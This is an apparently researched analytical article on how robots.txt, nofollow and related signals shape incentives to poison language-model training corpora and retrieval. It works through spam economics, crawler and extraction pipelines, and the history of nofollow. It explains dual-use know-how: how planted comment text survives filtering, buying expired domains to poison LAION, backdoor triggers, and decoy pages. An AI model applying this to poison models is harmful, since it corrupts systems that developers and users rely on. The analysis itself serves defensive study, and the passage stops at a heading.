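# How publisher signals and spam incentives affect the poisoning of AI training data

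## Crawler instructions, training corpora and data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training corpus, the collection of text from which the model first learns, to change how the finished model behaves. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, so anyone who can add text to a web page has some chance of getting it into a model's training data. Programs called crawlers collect this text by fetching web pages automatically. Website owners can give crawlers instructions through machine-readable notices called publisher signals, which can mark some pages as off limits, keep others out of search results, or declare that a link is not an endorsement. The people who designed these signals were thinking mainly of search engines and overloaded servers.

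Spammers have long profited by leaving links in blog comments and forums to raise the search ranking of their own pages. Search engines responded partly with a signal that denied such links ranking credit. Text from the same comment sections now enters training corpora. If the makers of corpora disregard publisher signals, planting text might be more rewarding than it otherwise would be, and this might raise poisoning pressure, the amount of effort adversaries find worth putting into poisoning. Whether it does depends on what each signal means and where someone could act on it between the web page and the model.

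### What each signal asks, and of whom

The oldest of these signals is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, traces it to February 1994, when Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed it after crawlers had swamped servers with requests. The file consists of groups of lines, and each group names a crawler and lists the paths it should leave alone. Two lines are enough to turn one crawler away from an entire site:

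```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

CCBot is the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive supplies many training corpora. The slash stands for every path on the site, and an asterisk in place of the crawler's name covers every crawler without its own group of rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version of these rules in 2022. Under that version, a missing file counts as permission to fetch everything, but a server error counts as a refusal for at least some weeks.

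Crawlers comply with robots.txt voluntarily. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who wants to keep a crawler out needs to require a password or block the crawler's network address. An IETF workshop report from the RFC Editor likewise distinguishes these active measures from declarative ones such as robots.txt and terms of service.

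Because the rules attach to names, a publisher can admit a search engine's crawler and refuse one that gathers training text. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and Google added Google-Extended, a name for AI opt-outs, that September. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced plans in October 2026 to support a shared training opt-out.

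Nofollow works on a much smaller scale, applying to individual links. A site owner adds the attribute `rel="nofollow"` to the link's tag in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The attribute dates from 2005, when the concern was comment spam. Search engines treat a link to a page as a kind of vote for it, and nofollow lets a site owner link without voting. Google (2019) says it suits links that should not imply endorsement, "including passing along ranking credit to another page".

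The same announcement added two variants, `ugc` (user-generated content) for links in comments and forum posts, and `sponsored` for paid links. Until then, Google had refused to count any nofollow link. From September 2019 it treated all three attributes as hints for ranking, and from March 2020 it also treated nofollow as a hint for crawling and indexing. Google expected to keep leaving most such links out of its rankings. According to its current documentation, a site owner can also use nofollow to ask Google not to crawl the linked page from that site, though Google may still find the page another way, such as through a link elsewhere.

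A site owner can put a noindex instruction in a page's HTML header or in the server's response to keep the page out of the results of search engines that support it. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains that the crawler has to fetch the page to find the instruction, so a robots.txt block keeps the crawler from seeing it. A noindex page behind such a block can therefore still appear in search results if other sites link to it. Noindex contains no request about AI training, so a corpus maker who keeps the page's text does not violate the instruction, even if the owner may not have wanted the text used.

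| Signal | Where it stands | Addressee | Request | Earliest point at which a crawler can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | File at the site's root | Any crawler, by name or by asterisk | Stay out of the listed paths | Before fetching a page |
| nofollow | Link tag, or header of a whole page | Search engines | Give the linked page no credit; preferably do not crawl it from here | After fetching the page |
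| ugc | Link tag | Google Search | Treat the link as a user's, not the site's | After fetching the page |
| sponsored | Link tag | Google Search | Treat the link as paid | After fetching the page |
| noindex | Page header or server response | Search engines that support it | Leave the page out of search results | On fetching the page |

### From a blog comment to a training corpus

Suppose a spammer leaves a comment on a gardening blog, with two sentences praising a loan company and a link. The blog's software marks the link `nofollow ugc`. What happens to the comment depends on a series of programs, most of them written without comments in mind.

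A crawler first has to choose the page. Common Crawl has archived a sample of the web since 2008, and *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on some filtered version of this archive. It supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens (words and word fragments) used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. In the period Baack studied, each monthly crawl took in three to five billion addresses. Common Crawl decided how many pages to take from a domain by its harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach the domain by following links. Every other domain adds one divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it, so a domain three links away adds a third. Common Crawl's engineers chose this measure partly because they thought it resisted spam better than the alternatives. It favours the gardening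 blog, if other sites have linked to it over the years, over the loan company's new website, but a spam comment on an established page also benefits from that page's standing.

Next the crawler checks robots.txt. If the blogger has published the two lines above, CCBot should stop there, and the page and its comment stay out of this archive. Otherwise the crawler downloads the page as the server sends it. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so its copies lack automated advertisements, whose text is loaded by script. Its copies usually do include comments, because, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found when they examined archived pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, users' comments are generally in the plain HTML. At this point the crawler can still read the link attributes and any noindex tag, and it can decide whether to queue the loan company's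 address for a later visit.

Common Crawl publishes the result in three forms. Common Crawl keeps the raw download in WARC files, metadata in WAT files and bare text in WET files. Among the metadata are the links from each page, but the WET files hold only extracted plain text. A corpus maker who starts from WET files, as those behind the widely used C4 corpus did, never sees a link attribute. Others start from the raw HTML and run an extractor of their own, a program that tries to keep a page's main text and throw away menus and other boilerplate. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three of them:

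- jusText, the extractor behind the Nemotron-CC corpus, sorts blocks of text by features such as length, the share of link text and the frequency of common words.
- Trafilatura, which the makers of FineWeb used, aims to capture more kinds of content, comments among them.
- Resiliparse, which DCLM's makers preferred for its speed, applies simple rules to tags and text patterns.

When Li and colleagues ran the same pages through each extractor and then through one fixed set of filters, only 39 percent of the pages that survived did so under more than one extractor. Whether a spam comment gets through therefore depends heavily on the choice of extractor, which corpus makers have usually made for speed or yield. In jusText, a high share of link text may count against the comment, but this test concerns layout and would apply equally to links without nofollow.

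Filtering comes after extraction. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo models, the filters include address blocklists, rules about length and repetition, a language detector, and a quality classifier that scores each document. Corpus makers also remove duplicates. The examples used to train a quality classifier determine which pages it scores highly. Baack describes how EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, trained one to prefer pages that resembled those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In that case a link did count as an endorsement, but because of Reddit votes rather than the attribute in the link's tag.

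These filters work on whole documents. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines do not distinguish a page's main text from fragments that its users submitted, so the two sentences about loans pass or fail together with the post about tomatoes. If the page passes, it joins the corpus as continuous text. During training, the model adjusts its parameters to predict each token from those before it, and only the wording indicates that a stranger wrote the last two sentences.

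Graf and colleagues turn this sequence into a formula for the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final corpus:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives crawling and extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each factor after the first is conditional on success at the previous step. Publisher signals could in principle lower the second factor, because robots.txt can prevent the crawl and an extractor that read the `ugc` link attribute could treat the surrounding passage as user-written. The attribute would still be an incomplete guide, because it marks only links and would miss comments without them.

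After extraction, the signals are lost unless someone has stored them separately. A corpus maker who kept each page's address could still check the site's robots.txt and drop the page if the file disallows it. Common Crawl has argued, in a post about machine-learning opt-outs, that publishers' directives must be "kept intact" for those who train models on its data.

### Three acts that pass for ignoring a signal

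Complaints that AI companies ignore publishers' signals can refer to three different acts, and an adversary gains something different from each.

A crawler violates a site owner's instructions most plainly when it fetches a page that robots.txt disallows. The owner loses control over the text, and anyone who has planted words on that page can get them into the training corpus despite the owner's attempt to keep the crawler out.

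It is less clear that a crawler does wrong by following a nofollow link. Google's documentation describes the attribute as a request not to crawl the linked page from the linking site, so a crawler that uses the link to discover the loan company's website goes against the blogger's preference. But the blogger has no authority over the loan company's pages, and the loan company would welcome the visit. A crawler that found the same address through a sitemap would not go against anyone's wishes. Counting nofollow links when ranking domains for a corpus would be more serious, because link spam would then increase a site's share of the crawl, much as it once raised a site's position in search results.

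Text extraction ordinarily discards the nofollow attribute and keeps the surrounding text. This breaks no instruction, because nofollow concerns only ranking credit, and a search engine that honours it may still index the words of the comment. A spammer who wants ranking credit gets none from the corpus, because plain text has no links to count. But an adversary who wants a model to learn a sentence needs only the text, so even perfect compliance with nofollow would not hinder them.

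The claim that corpus makers disregard publisher signals in general also needs qualifying. Common Crawl says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it will stop crawling any site whose robots.txt contains the two lines above, and that it will honour requests to crawl more slowly. It also says that it currently honours nofollow on links, though it notes that the attribute "is not meant for blocking access to content". If it ever stopped honouring nofollow, it says, it would use the links only to discover pages and would not record any association between the linked page and its source. The links would therefore still bring no ranking benefit. The page does not mention noindex.

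This stated policy covers only one crawler, and AI developers run others. Common Crawl also warns that some crawlers falsely identify themselves as CCBot, so a publisher's server logs can be misleading. Common Crawl runs the real CCBot from published network addresses so that site owners can check.

The sharper dispute is over pages already in the archive. Robots.txt applies only when a crawler visits, so a block added in 2026 does not affect copies made in 2019. This matters because corpus makers usually combine many years of crawls. Common Crawl keeps a registry of opt-outs and says it is committed to honouring legitimate requests, but publishers doubt this. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes a letter in which a trade group urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests covering dozens of news sites. Another group, Digital Content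 Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to Search Engine Land, the group's lawyers questioned whether Common Crawl had removed older material when it told publishers it was complying.

### Poisoning a corpus and manipulating retrieval

Poisoning requires an intent to change a model, which the loan company's spammer does not have. Graf and colleagues distinguish two such aims. An adversary may want to reach the model's users by having it repeat a claim or recommend a product. An adversary may also want to make the model itself less safe or less useful, for instance by teaching it to answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears.

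In either case, the planted text affects a model through training. It has to be on the page when a crawler visits and remain in the data after the steps above, and a developer then has to train a model on that data. Deleting the comment after that does not change the model, and Graf and colleagues note that fixing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

Many AI systems also use retrieval, looking up web pages or stored documents while they answer a question. Unlike training, this doesn't change their parameters. An adversary whose page is retrieved can influence the answer the same day, but loses that influence when the page disappears or drops out of the results. Where a system finds pages through a search engine, ranking determines which ones it reads, so link spam and nofollow affect retrieval much more directly than training.

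Researchers use the word "poisoning" for attacks on both training data and the text a model retrieves when it answers. *KEPo* (2026), for example, presents a "knowledge evolution poison" against systems that retrieve from a graph of linked facts, and no model is trained on the planted text in that attack. Some publisher signals also apply to both training and retrieval. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google's version of the new shared opt-out will also cover grounding, its term for giving its Gemini models outside material to answer from. A publisher who uses the opt-out to keep text out of Google's training will therefore also withhold it from some of Gemini's live answers.

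## Theory: what attackers and publishers gain when crawlers ignore signals

A publisher signal changes an adversary's behaviour only if it changes the effort or money needed to plant text, or the reward for planting it. These differ between a spammer, who writes on other people's pages, and a publisher, who controls the page and may have its own reasons to put false text there.

### When planting text pays

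Take a spammer who wants language models to recommend a loan company. Whether the attempt is worth the money depends on five quantities:

- c, the cost of each attempt to plant text on a page
- p, the inclusion probability
- k, the number of copies the corpus must contain before the finished model behaves differently
- q, the chance that the difference reaches users, since developers train a model further before releasing it
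- V, the value of that outcome to the spammer

Getting k copies into the corpus takes about k/p attempts, a calculation that Graf and colleagues also use to estimate how many pages an adversary would have to target. The attempts cost kc/p and the expected reward is qV, so the attack pays when

qV > kc/p

For example, if k = 200, p = 1 in 1,000 and c = one cent, the spammer has to make 200,000 attempts, which cost $2,000. If q is one in ten, V has to exceed $20,000. If p falls tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the same 200 copies take two million attempts and cost $20,000, and V has to exceed $200,000.

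The fall in p drives out spammers whose expected reward lies between $2,000 and $20,000. An adversary with more at stake, such as a government that values the result at $1 million, still profits but has to post ten times as often. Defences that lower p can therefore reduce the number of adversaries while increasing how much text the rest plant. Raising c tenfold would drive out the same spammers without giving anyone a reason to post more.

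Poisoning can cost far less when an adversary knows in advance which pages a dataset contains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. That is about 0.15 cents for each of 40,000 items, compared with $10 for each included page in the example above. The dataset's makers published web addresses instead of the image files, so anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could decide what later users downloaded from it. For those items p was close to one, whereas a comment spammer has no such list and must post widely.

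The inequality assumes that k is fixed, which means that a larger corpus offers no extra protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports this assumption for backdoors, attacks in which a chosen phrase triggers the planted behaviour. If an attack depends instead on the planted text's share of the corpus, k grows with the corpus, and so does the attacker's cost.

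Dividing k by p also gives only the average number of attempts needed. If the attempts were independent, 200,000 of them would have about an even chance of yielding 200 copies, and 230,000 would raise that chance to about 98 percent for an extra $300. But they are not independent, because similar text passes through the same extractor and filters each time, and a corpus maker who decides to strip out comments removes every copy at once. Extra posting can't offset that risk, so it has the same effect in the inequality as a low q.

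Other complications favour the spammer. Someone who already posts comments for other reasons needs almost no extra effort to word them for a model, which brings c close to zero. V may also be larger than it first appears, because many corpora draw on Common Crawl, so one campaign can reach several models.

A crawler that obeys robots.txt does little to deter this spammer. Suppose a quarter of the pages the spammer uses disallow a crawler that has been ignoring the rule. If the crawler starts to obey, p falls by a quarter and the spammer's cost rises from $2,000 to about $2,670. The actual increase would be smaller, because robots.txt is public and the spammer can skip pages that the crawler will not visit. Obeying robots.txt would deter the spammer more if pages open to both comments and crawlers became scarce.

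### Why nofollow cancels a link but not a mention

A spam comment on a gardening blog that praises a lender and links to its site can reward the spammer in three ways. The link can improve the site's search ranking, readers can click it, and a language model can learn the praise. Nofollow removes only the ranking benefit, because it applies to the link and there is no equivalent attribute for the text.

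The inequality also implies that, once the spammer has reached k copies, each attempt has earned roughly pqV/k on average. If qV is $4,000, that is two cents, twice the cost of posting. If qV is $1,000, it is half a cent, and poisoning alone would lose money. But if readers' clicks bring in another 0.6 cents, the comment earns 1.1 cents and makes a profit, which neither source of income would have done alone. Training can therefore revive comment spam that nofollow had made unprofitable.

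Nofollow matters more to spammers who plant text on their own websites. The inclusion probability p of that text depends on whether a crawler finds the site and how many of its pages it collects. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, suggests that attackers may use search engine optimisation, the practice of shaping pages and links to rank higher, so that crawlers pick up manipulated text. If a crawler honours nofollow when it ranks domains, links in spam comments don't raise p for the spammer's own pages.

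### How robots.txt sorts crawlers for a publisher

Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, argues that robots.txt worked for so long partly because websites wanted the traffic that search engines sent. Publishers could also respond to a crawler that broke the rules by blocking its network addresses, sending it garbage, or in some cases turning to regulators. Hardie writes that AI training reverses the adversarial relationship. In search, publishers exaggerated to get more attention than they deserved, whereas now the developer wants the publisher's text and sends no attention back.

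Publishers lose some visits even when AI systems name their sources. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, cites a study of web users who clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits with a summary. The figures are approximate because the researchers reran the recorded searches to work out who had seen a summary. They also concern live answers, whereas a model that learned from a page in training usually gives readers no link.

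A publisher in this position might serve a decoy page, filled with false or meaningless text, to spoil the corpus of an unwelcome crawler, but a search engine's crawler might pick it up too. For example, a publisher might face ten crawlers, two of which ignore robots.txt. It values a decoy in a disobedient crawler's corpus at $1 and loses $5 in traffic whenever an obedient crawler takes one. If it serves the decoy to all ten, it gains $2 and loses $40. If it puts the decoy on a path that robots.txt disallows for all crawlers, the eight obedient ones stay away, and the publisher gains $2 less the cost of hosting. If all ten obey, the decoy achieves nothing because no crawler fetches it.

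The robots.txt rule works as a screening device, a simple step that leads others to reveal their type by how they respond. Herley finds the same logic in fraud in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* Scammers lose time on replies from people who will never pay. An absurd email about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends less effort on people who would back out. Deceiving a search engine would hurt the publisher, and two lines of robots.txt lead obedient crawlers to stay away.

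This screening fails if a crawler's visit does not reveal how its operator behaves. Google, for example, has trained AI models on pages collected for search, and publishers can opt out using the Google-Extended name. Google's search crawler visits either way, so a publisher cannot tell from the visit whether Google will respect the opt-out, and a decoy would damage the site's search results. Hardie points out that a developer could also have collected an opted-out article from a copy on another site with no opt-out. Mapmakers used to draw invented "trap streets" to catch copyists, and Hardie suggests that an equivalent could help publishers to some degree. An invented detail that appears in only one copy can show where a model's text came from, and it need not harm the model.

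Decoys might also lead more developers to make their crawlers follow robots.txt, since a developer who expects garbage on disallowed pages has less to gain by fetching them. If every crawler then complied, publishers might take their decoys down, which would make ignoring robots.txt safe again. But an unvisited decoy takes few resources to keep, so publishers could leave it up as a deterrent. The deterrent would be weaker if developers could easily recognise decoys and filter them out.

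Payment would give publishers a different reason to cooperate. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that offers creators part of its AI revenue in return for sharing their work, and finds conditions under which all of them agree. The creator's consent matters in that model, but a crawler that can ignore a refusal has less reason to pay for consent, which is why *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as a preference signal "being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

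Crawlers that ignore signals may make adversaries of publishers who would otherwise have little interest in corrupting a model. Publishers also have an advantage over spammers because they need nobody's permission to put text on their own pages. Obeying robots.txt removes publishers' reason to serve decoys, though it barely changes spammers' incentives.

### Ranking as a game between publishers

Search researchers have long studied how authors respond when an algorithm determines whose text people see. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) examined the probability ranking principle, the rule that a search engine should list documents in order of their probability of being relevant. The rule works well for a fixed collection, and they asked whether it still does when publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher.

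In their simplest game, two publishers each choose a topic, and a publisher earns a point for every query where its page ranks first. Suppose two thirds of queries are about tomatoes and one third are about roses. If both publishers write about tomatoes, the engine picks between them at random and each earns an average of 1/3 of a point per query. Switching to roses would also earn 1/3, so neither gains by changing topic alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. People who search for roses find nothing, and the publishers together earn 2/3 when they could have earned 1 by covering different topics. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, or 1.5 in this example. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that no ranking rule can guarantee a lower price of anarchy in this game.

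The principle can fail when a page can cover both topics. Suppose a reader gets 0.9 as much from a mixed page as from a dedicated one. Ranking strictly by relevance puts the dedicated tomato page first on every tomato query, so a mixed page earns only 0.3, all of it from roses. Both publishers therefore stay with tomatoes. If the engine puts the mixed page first on one tomato query in ten, its publisher earns 0.36 and has a reason to switch. A few people searching for tomatoes get a slightly worse page, but those searching for roses now get an answer. Ben Basat and colleagues found a similar benefit where publishers know some topics better than others. There, the price of anarchy under strict relevance can come arbitrarily close to 2, while with two publishers a randomised rule keeps it to at most 1.683.

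A quality filter for a training corpus is also a selection rule that authors can respond to, so a filter that performs well on old pages may do worse on pages written to pass it. Ben Basat and colleagues' numerical results for search do not carry over to training corpora, because only one page can come first in a search, whereas a corpus has room for billions, and one spammer's success does not shut out another's. Random selection would not encourage variety in the same way either. Keeping a random half of the eligible pages would double a spammer's cost per included page, but it would also throw away half of the honest text. Ben Basat and colleagues also assume that publishers profit only when readers benefit and that the engine always recognises a relevant page. Neither assumption holds for spam.

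In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students play such a game. The students competed on 31 queries over eight rounds, usually five to a query, and earned course credit for ranking high. Each wrote documents of up to 150 words without knowing how the ranking worked, and from the second round on saw how all the competitors' documents had ranked in the previous round. Losers gradually made their documents more like the winners'. These changes were regular enough that a program could use them alone to predict, with 88 percent accuracy, which previous losers would win the next round. Predicting that they would all lose again would have been right 75 percent of the time.

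Copying the winner makes sense when a publisher knows almost nothing else about the ranking. In Raifer and colleagues' mathematical model, documents lie along a line, and the ranking score rises to a single peak and then falls. A document that lost to one on its right must be left of the peak, so only a move to the right can raise its score. The real ranking function was more complicated, but the students behaved much as the model predicts. However, they were not spammers, and the organisers penalised keyword stuffing and left links out of the competition. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) warn in *Competitive Search* that the same imitation could spread false claims if a page containing them ranked first.

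These contests may never settle. *The Search for Stability* (2023) describes two publishers who incur a penalty for moving away from what they originally wanted to write. One moves slightly closer to the query and takes first place, then the other moves closer still. Eventually the penalty becomes too large for one of them, and it returns to its original text. Its rival can then retreat almost as far, and the cycle starts again. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) extend the model to AI systems that cite sources in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. They prove that giving all the credit to the closest source can leave publishers with no stable outcome, although competition usually settled in their simulations when the system shared the credit more smoothly. Crawlers archive the pages these contests produce, so text written to win a citation can enter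 a training corpus with no extra effort from its author.

Making attacks less likely to succeed can encourage them when rivals are able to retaliate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two firms that can each manipulate how an AI search engine ranks their products. If one attacks, the other retaliates in every later round, and when both attacks succeed, the answers get worse and the market shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs 5 percent of the market's value per round, two successful attacks destroy 60 percent of that value, and firms value the next round's profit at 60 percent of the current round's. Under Hu's formula, an attack that works 90 percent of the time is unprofitable because the mutual attacks that follow would do too much damage. A defence that cuts the success rate to 56 percent reduces that damage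 enough to make attacking profitable.

This paradox is unlikely to arise in training, because rivals can rarely see each other's planted text and so can rarely retaliate. A lower p therefore just raises the cost of reaching k copies. Another of Hu's results does apply to training. If attacks with a low chance of success cost almost nothing, pushing that chance towards zero is not guaranteed to stop them. Spammers who already post comments are in this position, because they only have to change the wording.

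### Search and training compared

| | Search ranking | Training | Effect on poisoning pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | After the engine next crawls and ranks the page | After a crawl, the building of a corpus and the training of a model | Lowers it |
| Visibility of success | Anyone can look up a page's position | Inclusion shows only in published corpora, and influence on answers is hard to trace | Lowers it for adversaries who need proof |
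| Penalties | The engine can demote the site that benefits | A mention may not reveal who planted it | Raises it |
| Reversibility | The engine can drop the page or discount the link | Deleting the page does not change the model | Raises it if the effect survives later training |

Delay reduces the value of the reward. A spammer who could double their money elsewhere in a year should value $4,000 a year from now at $2,000 today, which would only just cover the cost in the first example. Delay also makes it harder to improve an attack. Raifer and colleagues' students could copy the winners because they saw a new ranking every round. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, ran repeated simulations of publishers competing for citations in AI answers, and the attacks adapted to conventional defences. Someone poisoning a training corpus gets far fewer rounds to adapt.

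A model's answer also doesn't show clearly whether an attack worked. If a chatbot recommends the loan company, it may have learned to do so from planted comments, from genuine reviews or from a page it just retrieved. That makes poisoning hard to sell to a client who wants evidence. Herley describes a similar problem for fraudsters with few potential victims, who need to find many victims before they can learn to recognise them. Published corpora partly help because anyone can search them for planted text, but finding the text there does not show that it changed a model.

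The same obscurity protects the adversary from punishment. A spam link has to lead to the site it promotes, so a search engine can demote that site. If a lender earns $50,000 from search and runs a 10 percent risk of losing it, link spam carries an expected penalty of $5,000, more than the total cost of posting in the first example. A sentence praising the lender could have come from a customer, an employee or a rival hoping to get it into trouble, so it doesn't show whom to penalize. If a corpus maker drops the page, the blog loses its place in the corpus and the lender's own site is unaffected.

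Poisoning is also harder to undo than link spam, which a search engine can stop counting. The planted text can remain in old crawls and enter the next corpus, which adds to V. How much this is worth depends on q. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that an attack meant to make a model useless persisted when planted text made up only 0.001 percent of the training data. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* did not show its attacks surviving realistic later training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the effect of planted brand preferences shrank after such training, with the largest drop in the larger models.

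Whether the lack of penalties makes up for the delay and uncertainty depends on who plants the text. It doesn't for a spammer who needs sales this month, unless clicks on the comments already cover their cost. A government spreading propaganda can wait several years and may not need to prove that any particular comment worked. A publisher who serves decoys out of anger at AI companies may need even less feedback, since seeing an unwelcome crawler take the page can be reward enough.

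## Historical evidence: what nofollow did to link spam

In January 2005 the largest search engines stopped giving ranking credit for links marked nofollow, but left the other rewards for comment spam in place. The change was a rough natural experiment, an event that can be used to study cause and effect though nobody planned it as research. If ranking credit was what made comment spam worth posting, the spam should have dwindled after the change.

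### The launch in January 2005

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005), by the engineer Matt Cutts and Jason Shellen of Google's blogging service Blogger, introduced nofollow on 18 January. It gave the example of a comment that invites readers to a discount pharmacy. Such a link earned money indirectly, by raising the pharmacy's position in search results so that people searching for pills found the site. Cutts and Shellen wrote that with nofollow, spammers would "get no benefit from abusing public areas like blog comments", and that the blog hosting the comment would not suffer in the rankings.

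Cutts and Shellen asked software makers to add the nofollow attribute automatically to every link a visitor could create, including those in comments, guestbooks and public visitor statistics. Most bloggers would not have to do anything, because a software update would mark the links for them. WordPress, Six Apart, LiveJournal and Flickr were among the first ten supporters.

Google had pitched the idea to its competitors a few weeks earlier, and Search Engine Watch called the result the first cooperative move by the major search engines in nearly ten years. But the engines did not all stop rewarding spam links at once. Google's crawler already recognised the attribute, while Yahoo told eWeek, a technology magazine, that it would do so in "the coming weeks". MSN planned to recognise it by the time it switched to its own search technology later that year. Ask Jeeves, the fourth large engine,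 did not join the announcement, although one of its vice presidents called nofollow a good idea in Search Engine Roundtable's *Ask Jeeves Response to the Nofollow Attribute For Links* (2005).

### What critics predicted

Some bloggers expected nofollow to end comment spam. Rosenberg (2005), in *Blows against the spampire*, wrote that the spammers "ought to go away" if blogging tools inserted the attribute automatically. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was also optimistic, but reported the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would post anyway in case they hit an undefended site.

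Simple arithmetic supports Pilgrim. Suppose an automated comment costs 0.01 cents to post and earns an average of 1 cent in ranking benefits on a blog without nofollow. If 90 percent of blogs adopt nofollow, the average comment still earns 0.1 cents, ten times its cost. Posting everywhere remains profitable until 99 percent of blogs adopt nofollow. A spammer could check each blog first and skip the protected ones, but this would save at most 0.01 cents per skipped blog, and fetching a page to check may cost about as much as posting. The protected blogs therefore get as much spam as the others.

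Under these conditions, a blog gains almost nothing from adopting nofollow unless other blogs do too. According to *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, Tim Starling wanted nofollow on by default in every installation of MediaWiki, the wiki software he helped develop and that Wikipedia runs on. Otherwise, he argued, spammers would "just continue to spam every wiki" because they couldn't be bothered to check which ones used it.

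In *More Spam To Follow*, Meyer (2005) predicted that nofollow would make comment spam worse, because Google had now confirmed that such spam worked. One of Meyer's readers replied that spammers could easily find that out themselves. A better reason for the prediction is that spammers would have to post more comments to get the same number of links that count. A spammer who needs 100 such links can post 100 comments when no blog uses nofollow, but has to post about 1,000 when 90 percent do. At 0.01 cents per comment, this raises the spammer's cost from one cent to ten.

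Other critics doubted that ranking credit was the main reward. Another of Meyer's readers argued that spammers wanted visitors, and that many of their sites disappeared too quickly to build up PageRank, Google's score for a page based on the links to it. *New nofollow tag cheers bloggers, but fails blogs?*, a round-up of reactions, noted that blogs would still fill with spam even if search engines could ignore it.

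Meyer also pointed out that owners of well-run blogs usually delete spam before it can do much for the linked site's ranking. Nofollow adds little protection there, but it takes credit away from useful links in honest comments. He suggested putting nofollow on new links for a week or two and then removing it from those that survived moderation.

### Comment spam after 2005

Measuring nofollow's effect on the volume of comment spam would require spam counts from before and after the launch, preferably from some blogs that adopted it and similar ones that did not. The available accounts of comment spam after 2005 contain no such comparison.

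Comment spam survived nofollow. *Spamming for Science* (West, Hayati and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that more than 75 percent of blog comments were spam. But this share would rise if people wrote fewer honest comments, even with no increase in spam, and there is no comparable figure from 2004, the year before nofollow was introduced.

In 2019 Google closed the comments on its blog for website owners. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes the company's explanation that most comments were "off-topic or even outright spammy". The same journalist wrote in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) that dealing with comment spam took about 20 minutes a day, even with good filters, and that nofollow had not prevented it. Gary Illyes of Google objected on Twitter.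 The journalist was right that spam had continued, but there might have been more without nofollow.

Comparing spam counts from before and after the launch would not show whether nofollow worked either, because bloggers were adopting other defences at the same time, and those alone might explain any drop. Seltzer (2005) reported in *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?* that a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, had largely stopped the spammers on one blog. Meyer used three layers of protection and said the outermost stopped about 99.9 percent of spam before it reached the moderation queue.

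### Wikipedia turns nofollow off and on

Wikipedia's developers switched on nofollow soon after its launch, and some editors objected. One said that volunteers already removed spam very quickly, and that it was a pleasure to add good links knowing they would raise the ranking of deserving sites. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted nofollow on by default in the MediaWiki software but off on Wikipedia itself. Most participants in a poll came to prefer keeping nofollow on unattended wikis and looking for alternatives on active ones.

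By the end of November 2005, Schwartz (2005) had reported that Wikipedia had removed the nofollow attribute. Wikipedia restored it to the English edition in early 2007. Search Engine Land's *Wikipedia Nofollows Links Again* attributes the decision to Wales and links it to a contest among search engine optimisers, which editors feared would bring an onslaught of spam. Those fears suggest that ranking credit attracted spammers to Wikipedia. Comparing spam counts from the periods with and without nofollow would be a better experiment than the one on blogs, although Wikipedia's readership and other defences were also changing.

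Even with nofollow on every link, a spammer might still have gained some ranking credit from Wikipedia. Starling pointed out that other websites republished its articles and that some of these mirrors would probably leave the attribute out. Search engines could then count the spammer's links on those mirrors.

WikiProject Spam, a group of volunteers who remove spam from Wikipedia, believed that nofollow had limited the incentive to post links. But when MER-C, Mabeenot and Bri (2019) revisited a 2011 interview about the group's work, MER-C, a veteran spam-fighter, did not know whether link spam had increased since then. MER-C no longer found link spam worth the time to pursue and had moved on to covert advertising, promotional text that closely imitates a normal encyclopedia article. Such text can persuade readers without a link, so nofollow does not affect it.

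### Making money from clicks alone

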